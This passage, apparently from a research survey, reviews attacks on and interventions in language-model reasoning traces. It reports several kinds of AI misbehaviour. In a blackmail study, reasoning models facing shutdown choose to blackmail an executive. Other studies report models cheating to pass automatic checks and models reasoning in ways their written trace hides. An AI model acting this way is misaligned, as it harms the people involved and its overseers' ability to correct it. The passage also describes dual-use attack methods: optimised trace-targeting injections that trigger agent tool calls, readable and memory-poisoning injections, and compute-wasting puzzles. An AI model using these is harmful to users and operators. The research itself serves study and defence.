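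Testing with greedy decoding can therefore make an attack look more reliable than it would be against an agent that samples its output. *From Expected Harmfulness to Likelihood* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the UDora tests on Llama 3.1 8B with sampled output. The sequential mode succeeded in 44% of cases on InjecAgent, 18% on WebShop and 62% on AgentHarm, and the joint mode in 46%, 17% and 61%.

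These figures are much lower than the original ones, but the new tests changed more than the sampling. The original tests started from text that the researchers had already optimised on another example, whereas the new ones started from scratch. The new tests also fixed the number of insertion places for each mode instead of reporting the best. GCG's success rate on InjecAgent fell even further, from 77% to 30%, so the drop is not limited to attacks that use edited traces. UDora kept its lead over GCG on all three sets of tasks.

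Xu and colleagues were also presenting a rival attack, and their figures vary between papers. *Pair-Aware Optimization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, reports similar results for UDora on InjecAgent but only 8% on WebShop. For a third attack, tested on AgentHarm with the same model, the two papers report 51% and 75%. An independent replication would be more convincing than either paper.

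Randomness can also help an attacker who can try more than once. In the invoice example, sampling produces "Pay" in 40% of runs even before the attack. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, studied attempts to get harmful text out of chatbots. Researchers usually judge such attacks by a single greedy answer, which makes the models look safer than they are. When Beyer and colleagues drew many answers instead, success rates rose by up to 37 percentage points for the same amount of computation.

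Those attackers could keep asking until they got what they wanted. Someone who plants text in an email may get only one run, but text on a popular web page could reach many agents, each sampling independently.

### Larger and newer models

UDora's main tests used two small models from 2024, but size alone doesn't seem to offer much protection if the attacker has full access. Li and colleagues reproduced UDora's search on Llama 3.1 70B and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, and got the agent to make the intended tool call in 87% to 94% of cases. The call only opened a web page, though, and it may be easier to get a model to do that than to transfer money.

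Their own attack is unusual in that it aims only to cause delay and expense for whoever runs the agent, not to extract a secret or trigger a harmful action. The agent finishes its task correctly but wastes time on a puzzle that it finds on the attacker's page. It wrote up to about ten times as much reasoning as usual, and a shopping task that normally took 30 seconds with Llama 3.1 70B took 325 seconds.

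Results were more mixed for Qwen3-8B, a newer small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In *Pair-Aware Optimization*, UDora succeeded in only 3% to 5% of InjecAgent cases with Qwen, compared with 45% to 48% for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers had switched off Qwen's longer reasoning mode, so that mode can't explain its resistance on InjecAgent. Qwen was no safer when the user made the harmful request, as in AgentHarm, where UDora succeeded in about 81% of cases. The paper's new attack also raised the success rate against Qwen on InjecAgent to 34%.

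For closed models, much depends on whether text optimised on one model still works on another. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) tested this in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* with GCG, which uses a fixed target instead of an edited trace. They optimised text on a small Qwen model and selected cases in which it worked on that model. The text then succeeded in 22% to 36% of trials on larger Qwen models, at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and less than 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

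UDora would probably face the same difficulty on a model whose weights and token probabilities the attacker can't access, because it searches for similar strings of odd-looking tokens. These results don't measure UDora directly, though.

Hofer and colleagues also question how much an attacker gains from seeing inside the model. GCG chooses its changes using gradients, which indicate how a change in the input would affect the model's predictions. On the small Qwen model, changes picked at random worked about as well, with a success rate of roughly 33% against 25% for GCG. UDora's advantage over GCG may therefore come mainly from its choice of target, but confirming this would require a similar test of UDora itself.

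A model that resists optimised strings can still be vulnerable to prompt injection. Hofer and colleagues also used a language model to write readable injections and revise them based on the target's responses. The method needed no access to weights or probabilities. It succeeded in only 4.7% of trials on GPT-5, but it worked at least once in four attempts for 30% of the combinations of user task and attacker's goal.

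*Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports a similar contrast on newer models. A standard injection with fixed wording succeeded in 0% to 3.6% of trials, while injections written by a language model trained for the task succeeded against frontier models. Its injections also worked on models not used in its training, including GPT-6-Luna.

Other attackers may reach an agent's reasoning through its memory, the store of past material it consults. In *Stop Fixating on Prompts*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026) assume that the attacker can add a few entries to this memory but can't see inside the model or change the user's request. In question-answering tests, human reviewers judged the attack successful in 33% to 66% of cases with GPT-5 and 39% to 72% with Gemini 3 Pro, depending on the questions. The agents answered about as many questions correctly as they did without an attack, so a user would have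 had little reason to notice anything wrong.

Mao and colleagues did not compare their method with UDora, and the two need different kinds of access. UDora's high success rates show what an attacker can do with a copy of a small open model and a predictable trace. They do not measure the risk to an agent running on a current closed model, where readable injections and corrupted memory have so far been more effective.

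## Errors inserted at fixed points in a reasoning trace

An attacker using UDora edits only a copy of the agent's reasoning. Other researchers have edited the real trace to find out whether the change affects the answer. They stop a model partway through its reasoning, alter the text and let the model continue. Then they check its answer, usually against a known correct one.

Inserting an error at a fixed point requires control of the software that runs the model, so it is mainly an experimental method. However, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Stepwise Reasoning Disruption Attack of LLMs*, present it as an attack and name third-party platforms that connect users to a model as a possible route. Experimenters usually choose the point by how far through the trace it is, such as 30% of the way.

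### Seven changes at five points

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open-weight models with between 1.5 and 32 billion weights. They used 1,157 problems in maths, science and logic that all nine models had solved. They cut each model's own trace about 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through and made one of seven changes there. They then sampled eight continuations of the altered text from the same model. The experiment produced about 2.9 million traces.

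| Change | What the researchers did | Median change in trace length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another model's step | Added a next step written by a different model | +6% |
| Paraphrase | Reworded the whole trace up to that point | −37% |
| Random characters | Scattered them through the last step | +18% |
| Irrelevant text | Replaced the last step with a paragraph from Wikipedia | +158% |
| Wrong step | Added a plausible but wrong step | +16% |
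| False fact | Inserted an invented mathematical statement | +20% |
| Unrelated reasoning | Replaced the last step with the start of reasoning on another topic | +35% |

Most models still solved most problems after every kind of change. Early changes did more harm than late ones, and larger models generally recovered more often. When the researchers inserted a wrong step 30% of the way through a model's reasoning on the logic problems, the smallest model got 63% of its continuations right, while the other eight got between 94% and nearly 100%. After five wrong steps, each separated from the next by a paragraph of the model's own reasoning, the smallest model fell to 46%, while the two most robust models stayed at 99%.

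Recovery seems to depend much more on the model that continues the trace than on the one that began it. When QwQ, a model with 32 billion weights, continued altered traces from the smallest model, it usually solved 97% of the problems. When the smallest model continued altered traces from QwQ, it solved 67%, about the same as with its own traces.

The last column of the table gives the median for the nine models and excludes the inserted text. A wrong step typically added much less length than an irrelevant paragraph. Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote about five times as much as before even after the harmless extra step, so its longer traces probably have little to do with recovery. Still, a change that leaves the answer intact can make a run slower and more expensive, which was the only aim of the attack that used a time-wasting puzzle.

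### What counts as recovery

Because the models sample their text, the same altered trace can lead to a right answer in one continuation and a wrong one in the next. Von Recum and colleagues therefore used three criteria for passing: at least one of the eight continuations is right, a majority (at least five) are right, or all eight are right. A model with the same underlying reliability can get very different results under the three criteria.

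| Chance that one continuation is right | At least one of eight | At least five of eight | All eight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | Over 99.99% | 99.5% | 43% |
| 60% | 99.9% | 59% | 2% |
| 30% | 94% | 6% | Under 0.01% |

The researchers focused on the majority criterion because a few unlucky continuations hardly affect it. The criterion is suitable for testing whether a change usually derails a model, but it hides occasional failures. A model that goes wrong one time in ten gets an almost perfect score. An agent often has only one run to send the right email, so a 10% failure rate would matter to its user.

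The strictest criterion has the opposite problem. A model that would fail a problem on one try in ten without interference may still solve it once, which qualifies the problem for the test. The model would then get all eight continuations right only 43% of the time, even if the change did no harm.

### Doubt and paraphrasing

Models often expressed doubt just after a change. In one problem about a two-digit number, the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying by 9. The model continued with "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the correct equation.

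To measure expressions of doubt, von Recum and colleagues had a language model classify the 20 sentences after each change. In undisturbed traces, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. The share rose after every change except paraphrasing and returned to normal within about five sentences.

Doubt was only slightly more common in traces that reached the right answer, which is weak evidence that it causes recovery. Better evidence comes from a test in which the researchers added "Wait" after each change in the logic problems, to prompt the model to reconsider. When the change was unrelated reasoning near the start, the share of problems that models usually solved rose by about 20 percentage points. When the change was a wrong step, the share rose by less than one point, though most models had little room to improve. Prompting doubt therefore seems most useful when a model has lost track of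 the problem.

Paraphrasing caused the most consistent drop in accuracy, even though it was meant to preserve every step of the argument. It also removed many expressions of doubt, leaving them in only 7% of sentences. The models' continuations were similarly confident, with doubt in 8% of sentences. Seven of the nine models wrote shorter traces than before, while the other two wrote more than three times as much.

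Von Recum and colleagues conclude that the confident style discourages models from checking their work. This is plausible, but the paraphrases also replaced everything up to the cut, while most of the other changes affected a single step. Some paraphrases also lost part of the argument. When the researchers had a language model compare samples with the originals, it judged 7% of the maths paraphrases and 8% of the logic ones not equivalent.

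### Following, correcting or ignoring an error

A correct answer does not show how the model dealt with the error. In one problem from *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026), a boy has 14 buttons, receives 42 more and gives away half, which should leave him with 28. Suppose the trace wrongly states that 42 + 14 = 54.

- In error propagation, the model halves 54 and answers 27. GPT-4o-mini, an older small model from OpenAI, did this.
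- In self-correction, the model points out that the sum is 56 and answers 28.
- In silent bypass, the model answers 28 without mentioning the mistake.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, counted how often each of these happened. Their main tests used Gemma-2-9B, a nine-billion-parameter Google model not trained specifically for long reasoning. They kept questions that the model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They then changed one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue.

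The questions came from GSM8K (school word problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks that were difficult for earlier models).

| Questions | Accuracy without changes | Silent bypass | Self-correction | Error propagation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

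The figures for bypass and self-correction are uncertain because they depend on how a language model was instructed to sort many of the continuations. Under different instructions, it labelled between 4% and 89% of the continuations without error propagation as bypass. Two human annotators, who agreed on 97% of cases, found that the model had overcounted self-correction under the main instructions.

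The figures for error propagation are more reliable, except on BIG-Bench Hard, where the automatic scoring marked some right answers as wrong. In a random sample, the annotators found error propagation in 24% of BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% under the original labels. They found it in 15% of MMLU cases and none of the GSM8K cases. Errors still propagated most often on the hardest questions, but the differences were smaller than in the table.

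### Hard questions or harmful errors

The kind of error also differed across the three sets of questions. On GSM8K, Jia and Mu changed a number or an arithmetic operation. On the other two, they inserted misleading text, such as a confident statement that a wrong option was correct. The low rate on GSM8K could have been due to the kind of error rather than the easy questions, so they tried both kinds on GSM8K and on multistep arithmetic, a BIG-Bench Hard task. The table shows how often the errors propagated.

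| Error | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Misleading text | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Both kinds of error propagated more often on multistep arithmetic. Jia and Mu fitted a statistical model to all their results and attribute 98.8% of the variation it explains to task difficulty and only 0.8% to the kind of error. This split probably overstates the role of difficulty. On multistep arithmetic, changing the kind of error more than tripled the propagation rate. The analysis also treats this task as the hardest, although misleading text propagated less often there than on the average MMLU question.

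Wrong numbers seem to do the most harm when the model needs them to work out the answer. On two other BIG-Bench Hard tasks, counting objects and evaluating logical expressions, wrong numbers propagated slightly less often than misleading text. The size of the numerical error hardly mattered.

The differences between MMLU subjects are better evidence that difficulty matters, because the format and the kinds of error were the same in every subject. Error propagation ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts.

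### Why one study found so much more recovery

Both studies used only problems that the model under test had solved, but von Recum and colleagues also required the other eight models to have solved them. A problem that a model with 1.5 billion weights can solve is probably easy for one with 32 billion. Jia and Mu did not require this, so they kept many questions close to the limit of Gemma's ability. Gemma may have guessed some of the multiple-choice answers.

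Training also matters. All the models in the first study had learned to write long reasoning traces, but Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B had not. Jia and Mu found error propagation rates in Llama 3.1 8B of 12% on GSM8K, 63% on MMLU and 66% on BIG-Bench Hard.

Both studies tested a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Jia and Mu found rates of only 5%, 3% and 17% for it on the same three sets. On von Recum and colleagues' logic problems, which also came from BIG-Bench Hard, about 6% of its continuations were wrong after one inserted error. These figures suggest that training explains much of the difference between the studies, and that the choice of problems explains some of the rest. The comparison is rough because Jia and Mu changed the explanation that this model writes after its reasoning, not the reasoning itself.

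Neither study measures how well models recover from their own mistakes. An inserted error interrupts a solution the model was able to find, whereas a model's own error may mean it can't solve the problem. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) examined a small model's failures on competition maths. The model's errors often appeared early and spread through later steps that looked consistent with one another. Sometimes the model could still reach the right answer from the same point.

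### Larger and more recent models

Aravindan and Kejriwal tested 13 models, including several commercial ones from late 2025. They gave each model the beginning of a worked solution to a GSM8K problem, either correct or altered, and had it finish the solution. They used 100 problems for each type of change. The table shows how a calculation error affected the accuracy of seven of the models.

| Model | Correct beginning | Calculation error |
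| --- | --- | --- |
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 98% |

With only 100 problems, differences of a few points between the larger models could be due to chance, but small models were clearly more vulnerable. Across all 13 models, accuracy fell by an average of 18 points after a calculation error. It fell by 9 points when the researchers changed a unit, such as minutes to seconds, although some of the questions did not specify a unit for the answer. Attributing a false equation to the problem's author lowered accuracy by 3 points on average, leaving out steps lowered it by 2, and adding irrelevant details made almost no difference.

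Llama 3.1 8B lost 35 points after a calculation error, far more than the 12% error propagation that Jia and Mu found on the same set of problems. A likely reason is that the error was in a solution the model was given to complete, not in its own reasoning. The model may have trusted the solution as part of the task. In the published examples, the solution also stops right after the error, so the wrong number is the obvious starting point for the next step.

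Some models can recognise that someone else has written part of their text. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models about preferences, such as whether they would choose independent or blockbuster games. They kept the questions that a model answered consistently, then inserted reasoning that favoured the option the model had not chosen.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual choice in 49% of cases. When the researchers then asked whether the earlier text was its own, it recognised the insertion about 35% of the time. It never denied writing text that it had written. In a quarter of cases, it returned to its usual choice but still accepted the inserted text as its own. An unfamiliar style mainly affected whether models recognised the insertion, while an unfamiliar preference mainly affected whether they returned to their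 usual choice.

Inserted reasoning may have had more influence here than in the maths tests because a preference has no right answer for the model to check. Wang and colleagues couldn't edit Claude's reasoning trace, so they put the inserted reasoning at the start of its visible reply. The result may not apply to reasoning inserted in a real trace.

### Why late changes do less harm

An error's position affected Gemma-2-9B much as it had affected the nine reasoning models. In Jia and Mu's tests, errors inserted a quarter of the way through the trace propagated in 33.5% of cases, compared with 27.4% at the halfway point and 22.5% at three quarters. This is partly because a late error has fewer steps left to affect, and probably also because the model has often settled on an answer by then.

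Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point at which a model commits to its answer. They cut traces after each sentence and had the model answer immediately. In many cases, a single sentence took the model from no clear answer to the one it would eventually give. This happened 13% to 23% of the way through the trace for a recent Gemma model, depending on the questions, and 43% to 68% of the way through for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The models often went on to question and recheck their answers, but the rest of the trace hardly changed the outcome, so expressions of doubt at that stage may have little effect.

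The researchers also altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition maths. When they changed a fifth of the numbers before this point and made the model answer there, it kept its original answer in 61% of cases. When they instead changed a fifth of the numbers after this point, it kept its answer in 95%. With half the numbers changed, the figures were 27% and 72%. The two tests aren't fully comparable, because in the second the model could still read the intact first part of the trace.

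Something similar happens when a model chooses actions. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gpt-oss-20b moved through a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The model wrote a reasoning trace before each move, and the researchers tested which move it would make if it had to stop reasoning at different points in the trace. The preferred move changed six times on average before settling. In half of the 1,276 decisions, it had settled by 49% of the way through the trace.

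An attacker trying to change an action by editing the trace would therefore probably succeed more often by editing it early, though the best point varies with the model and the task.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Silent bypass implies that the written trace may not be the computation that produces the answer. If Gemma reaches 28 when the number to halve in the trace is 54, it must have obtained the right number in some other way, perhaps by recalculating from the question or by using earlier steps that were still correct.

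More surprisingly, a model can give the right answer after a trace that stays wrong to the end. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic errors into the reasoning of four models. In one trace, the error 3 + 4 = 6 led the model to conclude that the answer was $20, but after the reasoning ended, it gave the correct answer, $18.

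Three versions of DeepSeek-R1 silently corrected the error in 55% to 78% of GSM8K cases and explicitly corrected it in fewer than 6%. A small Qwen model corrected it explicitly in 43% of cases and silently in 20%. Von Recum and colleagues scored only the final answers, so some of the recoveries they counted may have been silent.

The effect persisted on new problems that were not public, so answers memorized in training are unlikely to explain it. Phan and colleagues also tested whether the models were ignoring the trace and solving the problem again. In one experiment they hid the question from the model, and in another they made its answer begin with a phrase referring to its reasoning. The effect persisted in both. These tests don't quite rule out a fresh solution, because a trace often repeats the figures from the question, and an opening phrase doesn't guarantee that the model relies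 on what came before.

Silent recovery was much less common when the model made the errors itself. On ordinary GSM8K problems, the 8-billion-parameter R1 model's reasoning reached a wrong conclusion 17.5% of the time. The model's final answer was right in about one in nine of those cases.

Researchers can also look for the answer inside the model before it appears in the text. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to predict the final answer of the largest version of DeepSeek-R1 from the model's internal activations. On 215 of 522 MMLU questions, the program was at least 90% confident from the first step of the trace to the last. On harder science questions, its predictions improved gradually over the trace, which suggests that the model was using the trace to work out its answer.

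They also found that R1 backtracked or reconsidered about half as often per step when the program was confident throughout. Backtracking and reconsidering may therefore reflect real uncertainty, although they did not reliably coincide with changes in the predicted answer.

Hidden computation can go further in models specially trained for it. In *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?*, Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained models whose decisions followed a rule of several steps that never appeared in their written reasoning. The number of layers in a model limits how many steps it can carry out this way. The experiment shows that such reasoning is possible, but it does not show that ordinary models do it.

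The written trace can also determine what a model does. When Okcu and colleagues moved reasoning from one decision in the grid to another and made the model choose at once, its move tended to follow the transplanted text. Altering its internal values directly had much less effect. The models in von Recum and colleagues' tests, however, could continue reasoning and had a chance to notice that something was wrong.

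## Comparing runs when the reasoning is sampled

Two traces sampled from the same prompt usually differ even when nobody has interfered. An experimenter who edits one run and sees a different action therefore can't tell whether the edit or the sampling caused it.

The usual solution is to compare two groups of runs. The experimenter stops a trace at a chosen point, has the model write many continuations from there, and counts how often each outcome occurs, then does the same with an edited version of the trace. If the agent pays in 40 of 100 continuations before the edit and in 70 of 100 after it, the edit almost certainly made payment more likely, although no single continuation proves it. Both sets of counts are estimates, unlike the uniform distribution that statistical fault attacks on AES use as their standard.

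The accuracy of these estimates depends on the number of continuations. If an outcome has probability p, the share observed in n continuations typically misses p by about

√(p(1 − p) / n).

For p = 0.5 and n = 100, the typical error in a share is 5 percentage points. The typical error in the difference between two such shares is about 7 points, and chance alone produces a difference of more than 14 points about one time in twenty.

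| Continuations in each group | Difference that chance exceeds one time in twenty |
| --- | --- |
| 30 | 25 points |
| 100 | 14 points |
| 200 | 10 points |
| 1,000 | 4 points |

Halving the error takes four times as many continuations, so small effects are expensive to detect.

### Measuring the influence of one sentence

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used this approach to find out which sentences in a trace matter. They chose ten difficult maths problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time. For each problem, they took one trace that led to the right answer and one that led to a wrong one. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences.

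One study measured a sentence's influence by comparing 100 continuations written from just before it with 100 written from just after it. In the first group, the model was free to write something else, but it often wrote the same thing in different words. The study therefore used another model to compare meanings, and counted only the continuations that began with a sufficiently different sentence.

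They then measured how much the two sets of answers differed, using a standard quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ q(a) · ln(q(a) / p(a)),

where q(a) is the share of continuations that give answer a without the sentence, p(a) is the share with it, and the sum runs over all the answers. Suppose half the continuations without the sentence answer 19 and half answer 20, while with the sentence 80% answer 19 and 20% answer 20. Then D = 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.2), or about 0.22. If the sentence made no difference, D would be 0.

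Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt had the most influence on average, more than those that recalled a fact or carried out a calculation. An older method, which makes the model answer immediately at each point in its reasoning, had suggested that calculations matter most. The results differ because a calculation may be necessary for the answer but follow almost inevitably from an earlier plan, so the model repeats it if someone removes it.

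One of the problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model at first leaned towards 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits. The share of continuations that reached 19 fell steadily from the sixth sentence to the twelfth, then rose sharply at the thirteenth, which introduced the plan to convert the number to decimal first. Making the model answer immediately at that point did not reveal this change, because the model had not yet carried out the plan.

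The scores for individual sentences are less reliable than the averages. If the model was right about half the time, about seven sentences in a trace of 144 would show a difference of more than 14 points by chance, even if none had any influence. The method also takes a lot of computation, with about 14,400 continuations for a trace of average length. Someone who has found the important sentence in one trace must start again with the next, whereas an attack on round 8 of AES works for every message and key.

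### Turning points at a single token

A single token can also change the outcome. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) took one answer from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to each question. At every position in the answer, they had the model write 30 continuations from each alternative token with a probability of at least 5%. This used about a million tokens per answer. They then used a statistical test to look for positions where the likely outcome changed abruptly.

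| Task | Answers with at least one abrupt change |
| --- | --- |
| Simple puzzles about coin flips | 0% |
| Joining the last letters of several names | 63% |
| Multiple-choice maths problems (AQuA) | 30% |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 27% |
| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | 43% |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 32% |
| Writing a short story with one of two endings | 7% |

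In one HotpotQA answer, the model had to identify an actress born on 19 June 1972. The most common outcome was the correct answer, Robin Tunney, until the model wrote "Mia". After that, nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara, who was born on 19 June of a different year. Some turning points were harder to anticipate. In a problem about electricity use, the final answer depended on whether the model opened a bracket to add an unnecessary detail.

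With only 30 continuations per token, much of the variation from one position to the next is noise. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis with 200 continuations on 100 exam questions, using two models with eight billion parameters. For two questions, it used 1,000 continuations. The noise shrank almost exactly as the square-root rule predicts. With less noise, the line stayed flat or drifted slowly for long stretches and changed sharply at a few positions.

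Because of this pattern, researchers can run fewer continuations by pooling the counts from neighbouring positions wherever the line is flat. Bigelow and colleagues estimate that pooling makes each continuation about four times as useful without blurring the turning points, but the unpooled counts were slightly more accurate at the largest turning points.

### Foreign text and the model's own

The comparison also depends on where the new text comes from. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied four reasoning models in a fictional scenario. An email agent learns that its company is about to shut it down and finds compromising information about the executive responsible. To traces that led to blackmail, they added sentences that might discourage it, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern.

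The researchers wrote some of these sentences by hand or copied them from another model's trace or a different trace by the same model. These mostly had an effect close to zero. For comparison, the researchers had the model generate many possible next sentences at the same point and selected ones with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail altogether.

A model has no separate record of who wrote the text it is continuing, so any extra influence its own sentences have must come from their wording. In the published examples, a generated sentence often questions the specific idea the model has just considered, while a handwritten one expresses a general uncertainty that could appear anywhere. In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored about a quarter of the sentences it hadn't written, compared with 11% of its own.

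The result doesn't hold on maths problems, where the model ignored 9% of handwritten sentences but 32% of those it had generated. Macar and colleagues suggest that a correction depends less on its context in maths.

Generated sentences show what influences a model when nobody interferes, and foreign sentences show the effect of interfering.

After a sentence is removed, the same idea may come back later in the trace, so Macar and colleagues kept generating replacements until it no longer did. Statements about self-preservation, such as that survival was the model's main goal, disappeared after one to four attempts. Removing them hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail, though a reader of a single trace might well have taken them for the cause. Sentences that formulated a plan were harder to remove and had a larger effect on that choice.

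### Chosen and random places

If a few sentences have most of the influence, an edit should work best at a carefully chosen place. In 2026, researchers tested this on three reasoning models by adding steering text, meaning sentences that push a model towards a particular behaviour, while the models were writing their traces. They compared three methods:

- replacing telltale phrases with steering text wherever a program detected them
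- inserting the same text at random positions
- having the model rewrite the passage until the telltale phrase disappeared

Each method was tried in five settings. In some, the aim was protective, such as preventing blackmail, while in others it was to make the model comply with harmful requests.

Random insertion generally worked best. Targeted replacement did about as well only in a test of whether models cheat to pass an automatic check, and rewriting had little effect in any setting. On harmful requests, none of the methods had much effect unless the researchers also changed the prompt, because the model refused almost at once and left little reasoning to edit.

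Position may still matter despite this result. The random method could insert text several times in one trace, so some of it may have landed in a useful place. The targeted method relied on a list of phrases and often missed the intended moment. The researchers examined 30 of its failures on harmful requests and attributed 83% to missed phrases. In Li and colleagues' attack on a shopping agent, places chosen by how well the target fitted the trace had worked better than random ones. The 2026 result may therefore reflect the difficulty of recognising a good place more than the absence of one.

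Differences in how the two experiments used rewriting may also explain why its poor performance seems to contradict *Thought Branches*. Macar and colleagues selected new sentences that expressed doubt or another intended meaning. The later researchers accepted any passage without the telltale phrase, and the model often expressed the same intention in other words.

### Reusing the random draws

Another approach tries to restore the exact pair of runs. Sampling is random only because the program draws random numbers, so the program could record them and reuse them after an edit. Any difference between the two runs would then come from the edit. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) implements this for two eight-billion-parameter models.

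Their program scores each possible token by adding a random number from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of the token's probability. It then picks the token with the highest score. This selects each token with its original probability.

In the earlier invoice example, the first token is "Check" with probability 0.6 and "Pay" with probability 0.4. Suppose the random numbers are 0.2 for "Check" and 0.5 for "Pay", and rewording the invoice swaps the two probabilities.

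| Invoice | Score for "Check" | Score for "Pay" | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | −0.51 + 0.2 = −0.31 | −0.92 + 0.5 = −0.42 | Check |
| Reworded | −0.92 + 0.2 = −0.72 | −0.51 + 0.5 = −0.01 | Pay |

With these random numbers, the rewording changed the result. If it had instead raised the probability of "Check" to 0.7, the scores would have been −0.16 and −0.70, and the program would have picked "Check" again. With this method, the program's choice changes only if another token's probability rises relative to that of the token it first picked.

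Over many runs, reusing the draws removes most of the differences that have nothing to do with the edit.

| Change to the invoice | First token differs with fresh draws | First token differs with the same draws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 48% of pairs | 0% |
| Probabilities swapped | 52% of pairs | 20% |

With fresh draws, the edit is almost invisible in single pairs. With the same draws, every difference is a switch from "Check" to "Pay".

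But this depends on how the program samples. Suppose it draws one number between 0 and 1 and arranges the tokens along that range from most to least probable. For the original invoice, numbers up to 0.6 give "Check" and the rest give "Pay". For the reworded one, numbers up to 0.6 give "Pay" and the rest give "Check". The probabilities are the same as before, but reusing the number now changes the token in every run. Some runs switch from "Pay" to "Check", although "Pay" has become more likely.

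What the model would have written is therefore undefined until one specifies the sampling method. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, make the same point in general terms and justify the Gumbel method mainly by its simplicity and its long use in research on human choices. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that such methods always raise the probability of the token originally drawn. In the example, runs that began with "Check" still do so two thirds of the time after the swap, though that word's probability is now only 0.4. The method therefore creates some of the similarity between the two texts.

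An exact comparison also requires a record of the draws, and the same text must always give the same probabilities. The program matches draws to positions, so an inserted sentence that shifts the rest of the trace would pair each later draw with a different part of the argument.

Ravfogel and colleagues infer draws that could have produced a finished text, so they don't need the recording. Many different draws fit the same text, so the method gives a range of plausible alternatives instead of one definite answer. They used it to study changes to a model's weights. After an edit meant only to make the model place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris, unrelated sentences of up to 25 new tokens changed by about 10% to 15%.

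Even under ideal conditions, the paired texts soon diverge. Chatzi and colleagues took answers to 2,000 questions and made two altered versions of each, one with a token replaced in the first half and one with a token replaced in the second. The rest of the answer still changed when they reused the original random draws, though less than when they made new ones. In one story, they renamed a captain from Lyra to Maeve. The plot followed the original until she reached an island, but it ended with her reunited with her lost love instead of with regret. Small differences accumulate from token to token and are much harder to predict than the spread of a wrong byte through AES.

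### Why greedy decoding can still vary

Greedy decoding uses no random draws, so in principle the same prompt always gives the same trace, but on real servers it often doesn't. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, explained the main reason in a September 2025 post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

Computers round the results of their additions, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. A language model performs a huge number of such additions for every token.

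The same prompt can produce slightly different probabilities at busy and quiet times, because a server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how it divides up the additions. Thinking Machines Lab found that this was a more important cause of variation between runs than the unpredictable timing of the processor's parallel calculations, which many people had blamed. Usually the difference has no effect, but when two tokens are almost tied it can change which one comes first, and the rest of the text then diverges.

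The company asked a large Qwen model the same question 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were the same every time. At the next token, 992 answers said the physicist Richard Feynman was born in Queens, and the other eight said New York City. After the company rewrote the calculations so that they no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the new calculations took 42 seconds instead of 26.

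The developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, soon adopted the idea and reported an average slowdown of about a third. They also made sampling repeatable by computing Gumbel numbers from a fixed seed. Exact pairs are therefore possible for anyone who controls the server and accepts the slowdown. An outsider using a commercial service generally can't choose the batch. For the same reason, an attacker who uses a private copy of a model to plan an attack may get a different trace from the victim's server, even if both use greedy decoding.

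### Divergence along an agent's run

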